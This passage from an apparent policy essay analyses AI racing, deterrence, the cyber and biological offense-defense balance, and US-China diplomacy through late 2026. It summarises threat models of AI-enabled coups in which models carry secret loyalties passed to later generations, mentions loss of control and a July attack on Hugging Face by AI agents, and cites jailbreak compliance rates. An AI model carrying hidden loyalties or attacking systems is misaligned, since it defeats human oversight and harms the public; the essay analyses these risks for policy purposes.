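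*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of these problems. It recommends that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make data centers more transparent and build them far from cities. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) respond to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They restate the underlying prediction that capable states would likely threaten sabotage anyway rather than let a rival gain an insurmountable lead, and they think the right measures could stabilize the situation.

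This is a good reply to people who call the proposal dangerous, since a race could provoke sabotage with no rules, but a weaker one to people who say deterrence won't work. Governments can announce a red line, but they still have to detect when a rival crosses it. Transparency would help, but the rivals would already have to be cooperating on inspections. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can't say whether MAIM or a race carries the greater risk of nuclear war. They think deterrence could at least buy time for safety research and diplomacy.

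### How large an advantage would justify racing?

The RAND model gives a rough way to compare kinds of advantage. With the same odds as before, accelerating alone gains a country a fifth of the difference in value between first and second place. The last column shows the most added risk of disaster the country should accept if being first is worth 100 and a disaster would lose it 100.

| Kind of advantage | Value of being second | Gain from accelerating | Most added risk worth accepting |
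|---|---|---|---|
| Decisive | 0 | 20 | 20 percentage points |
| Large but limited | 70 | 6 | 6 percentage points |
| Short-lived | 95 | 1 | 1 percentage point |

The values in the second column are made up. The limits apply when the rival is holding back. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as victory would be good, all the limits are one-tenth as high.

A decisive advantage is the strongest reason for a country to race, but it is also the strongest reason for rivals to attack that country, and the risk of war counts toward the 20 points. A country racing for that advantage therefore has to keep control of what it builds and finish before its rivals can respond.

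If the first country to build AGI gained a large but limited advantage, it could grow richer, bargain harder and win more wars outside its rivals' territory. Those gains would justify a lot of investment, but they're a weak reason to accept much risk of extinction. If rivals soon copy or match the advantage, a country loses little by building AGI second.

If the leader is only months ahead of a nuclear-armed rival, one of the lower two rows seems more likely, unless an intelligence explosion speeds up one side well before the other. But Mateusz points out that an AI system could still destroy a great deal without being able to win a conflict for the country that built it. A government could then run most of the risks of a race even though winning it wouldn't let the country dominate the others.

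## Does advanced AI help attackers more than defenders?

A small group might use AI to do great harm without winning a war, for example by shutting down hospital computers or making a dangerous virus. Nuclear deterrence does little against attackers whom nobody can identify. How much this should worry us depends on the offense-defense balance, meaning how easy attacking is compared with defending.

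### How the balance shifts as both sides spend more

One common measure of the offense-defense balance is the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. If an attacker must spend $3 million to defeat a defense that cost $1 million, the ratio is 3 to 1. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues that this ratio can change when both sides spend more. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an army can go around it, so a wall along the whole border is much more than twice as useful.

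They apply the same reasoning to "zero-days", software flaws that an attacker has found and the defender hasn't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, the attacker finds *A* of them and the defender finds *D*, each at random. If the defender fixes everything it finds, the attacker is left with *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N* usable flaws on average. The second column below shows the result when *N* is 100 and both sides find the same number of flaws. The last two columns show what happens if defenders fix only some of the flaws they find, a case their model leaves out.

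| Flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If it fixes half | If it fixes one in eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

When attackers and defenders first use automated tools to find software flaws, they mostly find different ones, so better tools help attackers. Later, defenders have found nearly all the flaws, and better tools help defenders. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect this pattern if defenders can eventually find most flaws faster than programmers create new ones. The advantage shifts to defenders sooner if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws, but it never shifts if defenders fix half or less of what they find.

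The pattern also holds only if a defender can cover every point of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible in missile defense, because large numbers of defensive missiles would get in each other's way. They leave the question of attacks with pathogens to future work.

### What Claude Mythos Preview could do

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to the public because the model was too good at hacking. Instead, through a program called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organizations access so that they could repair their software first.

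Critics suspected that Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities were exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and distinguished finding a flaw from building an exploit for it. Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploit-building, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. The 90% confidence interval was wide, at three to 13 months, but the model was clearly a large advance.

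The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. Reports of serious flaws from 21 notable organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in free use of Anthropic's models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws on that budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners.

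So the clearest improvement was in the skill attackers need to turn a flaw into a break-in. Defenders benefit too, since a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and saves people time checking it.

After early tests, the UK's AI Security Institute couldn't tell whether Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems, Quinn reported for the news site Digit. By December 1, two later models had solved the institute's hardest hacking exercise, in which the testers had planted no flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

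### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Anthropic also scanned open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gave these totals for open-source projects as of November 2:

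| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, many without outside review | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

Maintainers had therefore patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. The dashboard had shown 421 patches in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). Over the following eight weeks, maintainers completed about 26 patches a week. At that pace, they would need more than three years to clear the remaining reports. The real backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken or trivial and Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix.

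Garrity, of the security company VulnCheck, found that Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as serious, while maintainers gave that rating to only 51.3% of the same flaws. His November update, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two. He takes this as evidence that the flaws were less dangerous than claimed. The evidence is ambiguous, though, since a flaw may go unexploited because someone fixed it in time.

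The public figures also leave out much of the benefit. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that outsiders can't count the flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly fix in their own products. Companies can evidently patch flaws faster than volunteers. Anthropic's business customers used a weaker public model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They were this fast mostly because they were fixing their own code.

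Anthropic plans to give maintainers less time to fix serious flaws before it publishes the details. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will normally wait 30 days instead of 90, according to its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*. The shorter deadline makes sense if attackers will soon find the same flaws themselves, but it could help attackers if maintainers can't keep up.

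Defenders can also try to rule out whole classes of flaws. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, sometimes after fixing bugs in them. Experts using older methods needed 20 person-years to verify a single operating system kernel, seL4. A proof holds against every attacker, however capable, but only for the property proved. One of the new proofs rules out memory crashes in certain test programs for inputs up to a set size, but it wouldn't stop someone from tricking an employee into giving up a password.

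### Attacks in late 2026

On November 3, Richard Horne, the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warned of a possible unprecedented rise in cyber incidents. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that developers were finding and fixing flaws faster than ever, and that experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in exploitation.

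Three weeks later the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributed the rise largely to hacking software that people could combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. None of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, but AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, which left less room for error at organizations that neglected basic security.

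This evidence suggests that AI favors attackers in the short run, but defenders may still be able to reduce their risk. If attackers mostly use old weaknesses, an organization that installs updates promptly and limits what it exposes to the internet is still much safer than one that doesn't. Limiting exposure also protects against some flaws that nobody has found yet, because an attacker can't directly reach a system that isn't online.

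Defenders face a disadvantage in using AI. The NCSC says in *One does not simply defend agentically* (2026) that they can't use it the way attackers can. For example, a criminal loses little if an AI agent fails a thousand times, but a hospital could lose a lot if its agent disconnected the wrong machine once.

### Restraint, or a head start for defenders?

If advanced AI helps attackers more than defenders, each more capable model adds danger once it spreads, which is a reason to slow down. But the attackers' advantage is also a reason to stay ahead if defenders can use the best models to fix weaknesses before attackers get equally good ones.

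A longer lead over attackers helps defenders. Suppose each new frontier model reveals 1,000 serious flaws and defenders can fix 100 a month. If attackers get an equally capable model after four months, 600 flaws are still open, but if they get it after ten months, all of them have been fixed.

Now suppose a new frontier model arrives every six months and each reveals another 1,000 flaws. Defenders fix only 600 in that time, so the backlog grows by 400 with each model, and no fixed lead will protect them for long. If a new model came every 12 months instead, they could fix all 1,000 before the next one arrived. Slower frontier progress can therefore help defenders even in cases where a longer lead wouldn't.

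But it matters who slows down. If only the leading companies do, and their lead shrinks from ten months to four, attackers will find 600 flaws open instead of none. So the example supports slowing everyone down, but it gives the leading companies a reason not to slow down alone. Doubling the number of fixes per month would also clear each batch, without requiring an agreement with anyone.

Glasswing combines restraint with staying ahead, because Anthropic delayed a model's release without slowing development. But the benefits are uneven. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that the program had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries by July but included no Chinese organizations. Amodei had also refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Fixes to open-source software protect Chinese users as well, but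 flaws in Chinese companies' own products remain unfixed. China could reasonably see an American lead in finding those flaws as a threat.

### The months before an open-weight model catches up

A company that keeps its model's weights private can block dangerous requests and cut off users who abuse the model. Anthropic relied on such safeguards when it released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos, to the public on June 9. Users can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model. Defenders therefore have their best chance to make repairs before an equally capable open-weight model appears.

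Open-weight models have recently trailed the frontier by about three to seven months on most measures. If hacking skills follow the same pattern, a model as good at hacking as Mythos Preview would become available for anyone to download some time between July and November 2026. That would give a company with its own security staff enough time to fix a great deal, but the open-source figures suggest that volunteer maintainers needed much longer.

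The Chinese company Moonshot removed cyberattack material from the training data of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro to make it safer. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the removal took away about a sixth of the improvement.

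That is a real reduction, since the model failed twice as often, but it gained little time. Much of a model's hacking ability probably comes from general skill at programming and solving problems, which no developer wants to remove. Someone with the model's weights could also train it further on the missing material.

### Biological weapons

Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts fear AI could favor attackers by helping states or small groups invent new biological weapons. The public evidence for this is thinner than for hacking, partly because researchers can't safely test the whole process.

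Models already did very well on tests of knowledge in 2025. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025) measured practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. OpenAI's o3 scored 44%, while expert virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions chosen to match their specialties.

People can know the answer to a question and still be unable to do the work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomized trial in which 153 people with little experience attempted a series of laboratory tasks. About 5% of those with AI help completed the core series, compared with about 7% of those who had only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The best estimate was that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible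 range ran from slightly less likely to more than twice as likely.

This is decent evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn beginners into capable virologists. It is much weaker evidence about late-2026 models, and it doesn't cover how much AI might help people who already have training.

Optimists reply that AI will also help design vaccines. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, doubts that new technologies usually shift the balance between attackers and defenders much. *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”* replies that the conflict deaths Tabarrok uses as evidence don't measure this balance, because they also depend on how often people choose to fight. A low number of deaths could mean that few people wanted to attack.

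Garfinkel and Dafoe's conditions give some reason to expect defense to be harder in biology than in software. A software company can send the same patch to millions of computers overnight, but a new vaccine needs testing, manufacturing and people willing to take it. Defenders also can't list every possible pathogen and protect against each in advance. General measures such as cleaner indoor air and stocks of good masks would cover many pathogens, but they take years of physical work that a faster AI model doesn't do. A few months' head start therefore helps defenders much less against a biological attack than against a cyberattack, which strengthens the case for restraint in biology, especially over releasing model weights.

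## Does it matter which country or company gets there first?

How much a head start is worth depends partly on what a rival would do with the same AI. One worry is about the winner's values, which will shape what happens next if it keeps control of its AI. Another is that some developers may be more likely than others to lose control of theirs. People who insist that the right country must win often treat these two worries as one.

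The winner's values matter only if the winner keeps control of the AI. As before, our victory is worth 1 and a rival's is worth *v* if the winner keeps control, and loss of control is worth 0. If both sides have the same chance *c* of keeping control, our winning is better than the rival's by *c* × (1 − *v*). With *v* at 0.3, this difference is 0.63 if *c* is 90%, but only about 0.18 if *c* is 25%. So someone who accepts the AI Futures Project's 75% risk of catastrophe should care much less about who wins than someone who accepts the 5 to 10% in surveys of AI researchers.

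The more careful side can be the better winner despite having worse values, because it is more likely to keep control. If *v* is 0.5, a rival with an 80% chance of keeping control is as good a winner as we would be with a 40% chance.

### The case that a Chinese victory would be much worse

*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei agrees with Bessent that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world. One reason is that he expects projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party to run alignment risks that American companies are carefully preventing. The other is that, even if those projects avoided the risks, he thinks they could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones.

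The argument about values is largely about whether a dictatorship could become permanent. Dictators have always needed soldiers, police and officials, who might one day refuse an order. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, argues that powerful AI may remove that need. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines robot police that obey one leader perfectly, and lie detection good enough to root out any disloyalty. Past dictatorships ended, but he thinks this kind might not. He favors democracy because he isn't sure that American values, or any others, are the right ones, and a free society can correct its mistakes.

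Anthropic and Aschenbrenner both point to China's record. Anthropic says security agencies in Xinjiang have combined facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications to repress people on a scale that human officers couldn't manage alone. China has also exported such technology to other autocrats, and its military uses DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Aschenbrenner adds the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threat to take Taiwan by force. He admits he doesn't know what China's leaders intend.

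This is strong evidence that the party would use better AI to control its own citizens, and a good reason for Taiwan to worry. It is much weaker evidence that China would try to rule everyone else, which it could do only with an enormous advantage. Amodei suggests in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Marines from the Second World War facing medieval swordsmen. But public estimates put the gap between American and Chinese models at months, and there is no sign yet that China has a three-year lead over any country.

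### The case that it matters less

Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, asks what China would be leading in. The United States might have the best model for mathematics while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters when it gives one side a specific capability the other can't counter, such as a cyberattack that nobody can detect or recover from. He accepts that the United States can't stop while China continues, and that democracies need enough AI to defend themselves. His argument therefore supports keeping up with China, which requires less haste than getting far ahead.

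Bauschard also accuses Amodei of contradicting himself by warning that AI may escape human control but treating it as an obedient weapon when he discusses China. That isn't quite fair, since the passage Bauschard quotes covers both possibilities. The complaint applies better to people who compare only the two governments' values and never ask whether either would keep control of its AI.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, doubts that Chinese success would spread authoritarian rule. In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, he compares this fear to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy. The internet didn't liberate China, Russia or Iran, and he sees little reason to expect Chinese technology to make free countries repressive. Users can also change a model's politics, as the American company Perplexity did when it once offered a version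 of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to remove the censorship.

Ding's argument is persuasive about exports but less so about conquest, which is what Aschenbrenner fears. Ding's research on how slowly armies adopt new technology won't reassure a reader who expects AI to automate its own development within a year or two.

A government can also repress its own people without threatening other countries, and a democracy can do great harm abroad. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that AI-enabled targeting featured prominently in the US military campaign against Iran, in which strikes caused mass civilian casualties. When reporters pressed Amodei about Anthropic's possible role in one strike, which reportedly killed around 120 children, he conceded that he didn't know how the military had used the system. He maintained that the use didn't violate the company's red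 lines because a human had made the final decision.

Anthropic had earlier refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The demand shows that an American government may want some of the powers people fear in Chinese hands. Anthropic's refusal is still evidence that the two countries differ, because a Chinese company would find it much harder to defy its government so openly.

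The value of *v* also depends on who is judging. Someone in Taiwan has good reason to set it very low, while someone in Iran might have little preference between the two possible winners.

### Who is more likely to keep control?

One argument for the Chinese Communist Party as the safer winner is that it is so preoccupied with holding on to power. A rogue AI would threaten the party's rule, and officials already supervise Chinese AI companies closely, so Beijing might step in sooner than Washington. But officials in an authoritarian system often have reasons to hide bad news from their superiors, and an engineer who warns the public may be risking their career or worse. American employees have more freedom to speak. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) recounts how the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and publicly accused both it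 and OpenAI, his previous employer, of gambling with people's lives. Nobody has tested which system would respond better to a model that was slipping out of control.

Published safety practices are easier to compare. For the Future of Life Institute's index, seven experts graded nine companies using evidence available up to June 3, 2026. "Safety frameworks" are a company's rules for identifying and handling serious risks. "Existential safety" covers a company's strategy, monitoring and research for preventing the worst outcomes.

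| Company | Country | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | US | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | US | C | C | D |
| Meta | US | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai | China | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | US | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | F | F | F |
| Mistral | France | F | F | F |

The three leading American companies scored clearly higher than the Chinese ones, which supports Amodei's claim about alignment risks. But xAI scored below two Chinese companies, so an American winner wouldn't necessarily be a careful one. The last column is more worrying, because even the best companies got only a D+ for the work that matters most for keeping control of very powerful AI.

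Other evidence favors the American companies. Anthropic cites a US government test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. Anthropic also reports that, as of 2025, only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results. But Anthropic competes with these developers, so it is not a neutral judge of them, and refusing malicious requests is a different problem from keeping control of an AI system.

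The index will give poor grades to a careful company that publishes little, and the panel didn't grade Moonshot, which had the best Chinese model by September. The index's evidence also predates the July attack on Hugging Face by agents from OpenAI, which ranks second in the table. The grades are useful for ranking companies, but they don't measure how likely any of them is to lose control.

### A democracy could win and then stop being one

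If alignment works, AI will do what the people in charge of it want, and those people may not want to answer to voters or courts. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), from Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how a small group or even one person could use AI to seize power in an established democracy.

Today a coup needs soldiers, and in mature democracies soldiers mostly stay loyal to the constitution and expect others to do the same. Machines could remove that obstacle. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and so gain an army that follows illegal orders. The head of an AI company might replace staff with obedient AI, then order it to build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation could pass the loyalty on until it reached systems that the military buys. Or a few insiders might keep the best models for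 themselves and use them to plan a takeover or hack the army's robots. They might not need the whole army, since coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

These scenarios require AI far more capable than the models of early 2025, when Forethought published the report. Some also require governments to hand over a lot of military work to machines. Racing makes this handover more likely, because a government that fears falling behind has less patience for checking whom its weapons will obey.

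A race may also encourage a government to merge its country's AI companies into one national project. Armstrong and colleagues recommended such mergers to improve safety, but Forethought's researchers worry that a single project would have no rival able to check its power. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, their best guess is that centralizing Western development would probably do more harm than good, though they are very uncertain.

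Who runs the project matters too. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up effectively ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company and can take it over by force. A government project doesn't face those constraints.

We can add this danger to the earlier calculation. Suppose our victory has a one-in-five chance of ending in dictatorship at home, and we value that dictatorship at 0.3, the same as a rival's victory. Our victory is then worth 0.86 instead of 1, even if we are certain to keep control of the AI. The advantage of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.56. If each side also has only an even chance of keeping control, the advantage falls to 0.28, less than half of the 0.7 we get by comparing only democracy with dictatorship.

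Amodei accepts much of this. He writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either governments or companies. He wants courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, and would ban the use of these weapons against Americans at home. He proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI as good as the government's. Forethought recommends independent audits of AI systems for secret loyalties, and wants governments to buy military AI from several suppliers so that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup.

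Such safeguards would make a democratic victory worth more, but they have to be in place before anyone has AI powerful enough to ignore them. If a government waits until after the race, nobody may be left with the power to impose them.

### Why a safety-minded company might race

Companies can reason about each other much as countries do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to build AI carefully, succeed commercially and get companies to compete on safety. He calls this a "race to the top". If careless companies will build powerful AI anyway, a more careful one may reduce the danger by building it too.

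Suppose two companies each put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if they build AGI first and 30% if their rival does, and hurrying adds ten percentage points to either figure. If neither hurries and each has an even chance of winning, both see a total risk of 25%. If each expects the other to hurry, a company that holds back expects its rival to win, with a 40% risk. If it hurries too, it has an even chance of winning, and the risk is 35%. So each company hurries, sincerely believing that this lowers the risk by five points, but the risk ends up ten points higher than if neither had hurried.

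Companies also have commercial reasons to race. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for a slowdown. He doubts that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine. Even an honest company will find it easier to believe that it should be first if it has a lot to gain from being first.

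AI companies have shown little sign of a race to the top on safety since late 2025. When the Future of Life Institute regraded eight companies from its previous safety index, four received a lower overall grade, three stayed the same and only Meta improved. The new index added measures of safety incidents and military use, which may explain some of the change. The institute also found that several companies had published fuller safety frameworks, but it noted that legal deadlines in the United States and Europe were approaching, so it is hard to credit competition for the improvement.

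Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models approached dangerous limits, and some made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a voluntary system eroding before governments have put a durable one in place. A company that considers itself safer than its rivals has an understandable reason to drop such a pledge, because pausing alone would let them get ahead.

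### One government can bind its own companies

In the example with two companies, a rule that stopped both from hurrying would bring the risk back down from 35% to 25%. Neither would have to trust the other or lose its position in the race. Companies can't easily arrange this among themselves, partly because of antitrust law, but a government can require it of all of them at once.

The US government has already shown that it can act quickly. Within days of Claude Fable 5's public release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend the model on national security grounds, according to the Future of Life Institute. The government later applied similar restrictions to OpenAI's Sol model. These orders show that even the leading developers must answer to the government, but they concerned access to finished models, so they don't prove that it could control the pace of research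 inside a company.

If the United States and China agree to slow down, no world government can order either to comply, and each can leave the agreement if it is willing to bear the consequences. Amodei told ChinaTalk that if the two countries were evenly matched, it would be rational for both to keep advancing AI because of its economic and military value. Two American companies might feel the same pressure, but Congress could change their incentives with a single law.

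A government may not be willing to impose binding rules on its AI companies. If it thinks it is in a race with China, it may prefer them to hurry, and companies lobby over the rules that would bind them. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, also warns that binding rules can destroy economic value and coerce people who doubt the risks and might be right.

American law could bind five of the nine companies in the index, including the top four. It couldn't make the Chinese companies slow down, so a long slowdown would still depend on how Beijing responded.

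## Would China slow down if the United States did?

Nobody knows how China would respond to American restraint, because the US government has never offered any. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some kinds are stronger than others.

| Kind of evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|
| Official statements | Weak. They cost little, and a government may reject in public what it would bargain over in private. |
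| Conduct in talks | Weak so far. It shows what each side will discuss, but neither has had to give anything up. |
| Spending | Moderate. Money is hard to fake, but low spending may reflect a shortage of chips. |
| Rules for its own companies | Moderate. They impose real costs, but many serve censorship as well as safety. |
| Past arms control | Moderate. The stakes were real, but the weapons and most of the leaders were different. |

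The best evidence would be a costly step that China took after the United States had taken one first. There is no such case in AI, but there is one in nuclear testing. The United States stopped testing in 1992. China carried out seven more tests between October 1993 and July 1996, then halted and signed the treaty banning them. It had carried out 45 tests in all, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. (American officials have since accused China of small secret tests, which it denies.)

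China stopped testing too, but only after almost four years, when it had finished its test series and a treaty was about to bind its rivals. A delay that long in AI would far exceed an American lead of four to seven months.

China has been less willing to limit its number of warheads. In 2020 it refused to join arms control talks between the United States and Russia, pointing out that its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. The Pentagon's estimate of that arsenal rose from the low 200s that year to more than 600 by 2024. Nuclear arms came up again on November 19, 2026, when Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way talks. The Associated Press's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026) says the meeting could prove historic or be a quickly forgotten photo opportunity.

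### The diplomacy of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May. China's Foreign Ministry then announced that they had agreed to start a dialogue on AI between the two governments, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that he wanted some guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any while the two countries were competing. Bessent described the narrower aim of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. Both governments could want that without either slowing down.

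The United States and China had first met to discuss AI in May 2024. The meeting produced no joint statement or project, and the Chinese side used it to object to American controls on AI chips. That November, however, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026, within days of Amodei's essay calling for pacing, China's Foreign Ministry dismissed his call as "fearmongering" (Leicht and Singer, 2026, *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*). Scott Singer, who studies China at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this partly reflects fierce opposition to any American attempt to contain China's economy. Amodei had given Beijing some grounds to suspect such an attempt by writing that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead.

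The dismissal is therefore weak evidence of how China would respond to an offer of equal restraint. Suppose we initially put the chance that China would accept a serious offer at 40%. If a government that would accept had an 80% chance of dismissing the essay, and one that would refuse had a 95% chance, the dismissal lowers our estimate only to 36%.

Talks about AI risks went ahead anyway. On September 20, Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan. The two sides did not discuss chip export controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). Four days later, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two countries had held their first AI dialogue under their existing trade consultation mechanism (Global Times, 2026, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*). The 2024 talks were separate, and the Foreign Ministry led them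 for China.

Xi was in Washington on a state visit that week. At the end of the visit, both governments announced a channel for AI-related incidents and a continuing dialogue, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) noted that the Foreign Ministry's one-page statement gave few details. The White House said the leaders had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), though China's state news agency kept calling it artificial intelligence.

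On September 28 the Foreign Ministry said China was willing to keep up these exchanges but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). Within about two weeks, the ministry had dismissed a slowdown and welcomed talks about risk. These positions are consistent, because the dialogue described in *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) includes no commitment to slow AI development.

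It is unclear whether the November round took place as a separate meeting. On November 10, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the two sides had spoken at a technical level but had nothing to announce (IANS, *US-China AI talks still unfinished, says Rubio*, 2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described the talks as expected and reported that public statements didn't explain who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert. No announcement of a separate session has surfaced since, though officials may have met quietly.

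Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI act autonomously in major military operations (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The official Chinese account doesn't mention the military pledge. In it, Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and always keep AI under human control (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

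Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Xi sounds more interested in restraint than Trump, but he didn't propose a limit that would bind Chinese companies, and China loses less by endorsing common rules because it is behind.

### Is China racing to AGI?

A country that isn't racing might be easier to bring into an agreement. Under Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's definition, China is racing only if its main aim in AI is to reach AGI first. Its published plans suggest other priorities. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is meant to spread AI through industry, science, consumer products and public services. It targets more than 70% adoption of new AI devices, agents and similar applications by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but sets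 no date for AGI.

China's leaders haven't ignored AGI, however. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's top decision-making body, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence" and preventing its risks. The Chinese phrase can also mean general-purpose AI, so it's hard to tell how ambitious the leaders meant to be.

Some company heads are much clearer about pursuing AGI. In a 2024 interview that ChinaTalk translated, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that his company was aiming for AGI and that its problem was access to advanced chips, not money. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, called AGI the company's first goal in February 2025, and by September he was describing it as a step toward superintelligence. Some of China's leading companies may therefore be racing even if the state isn't.

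Their spending is still modest by American standards. In 2025, Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud computing and AI over three years, and later said it would spend more. In early 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest roughly $650 billion combined that year. That is about $160 billion per company, around nine times the yearly average of Alibaba's original pledge. China isn't matching the American effort, but if Liang is right about chips, it may still want to.

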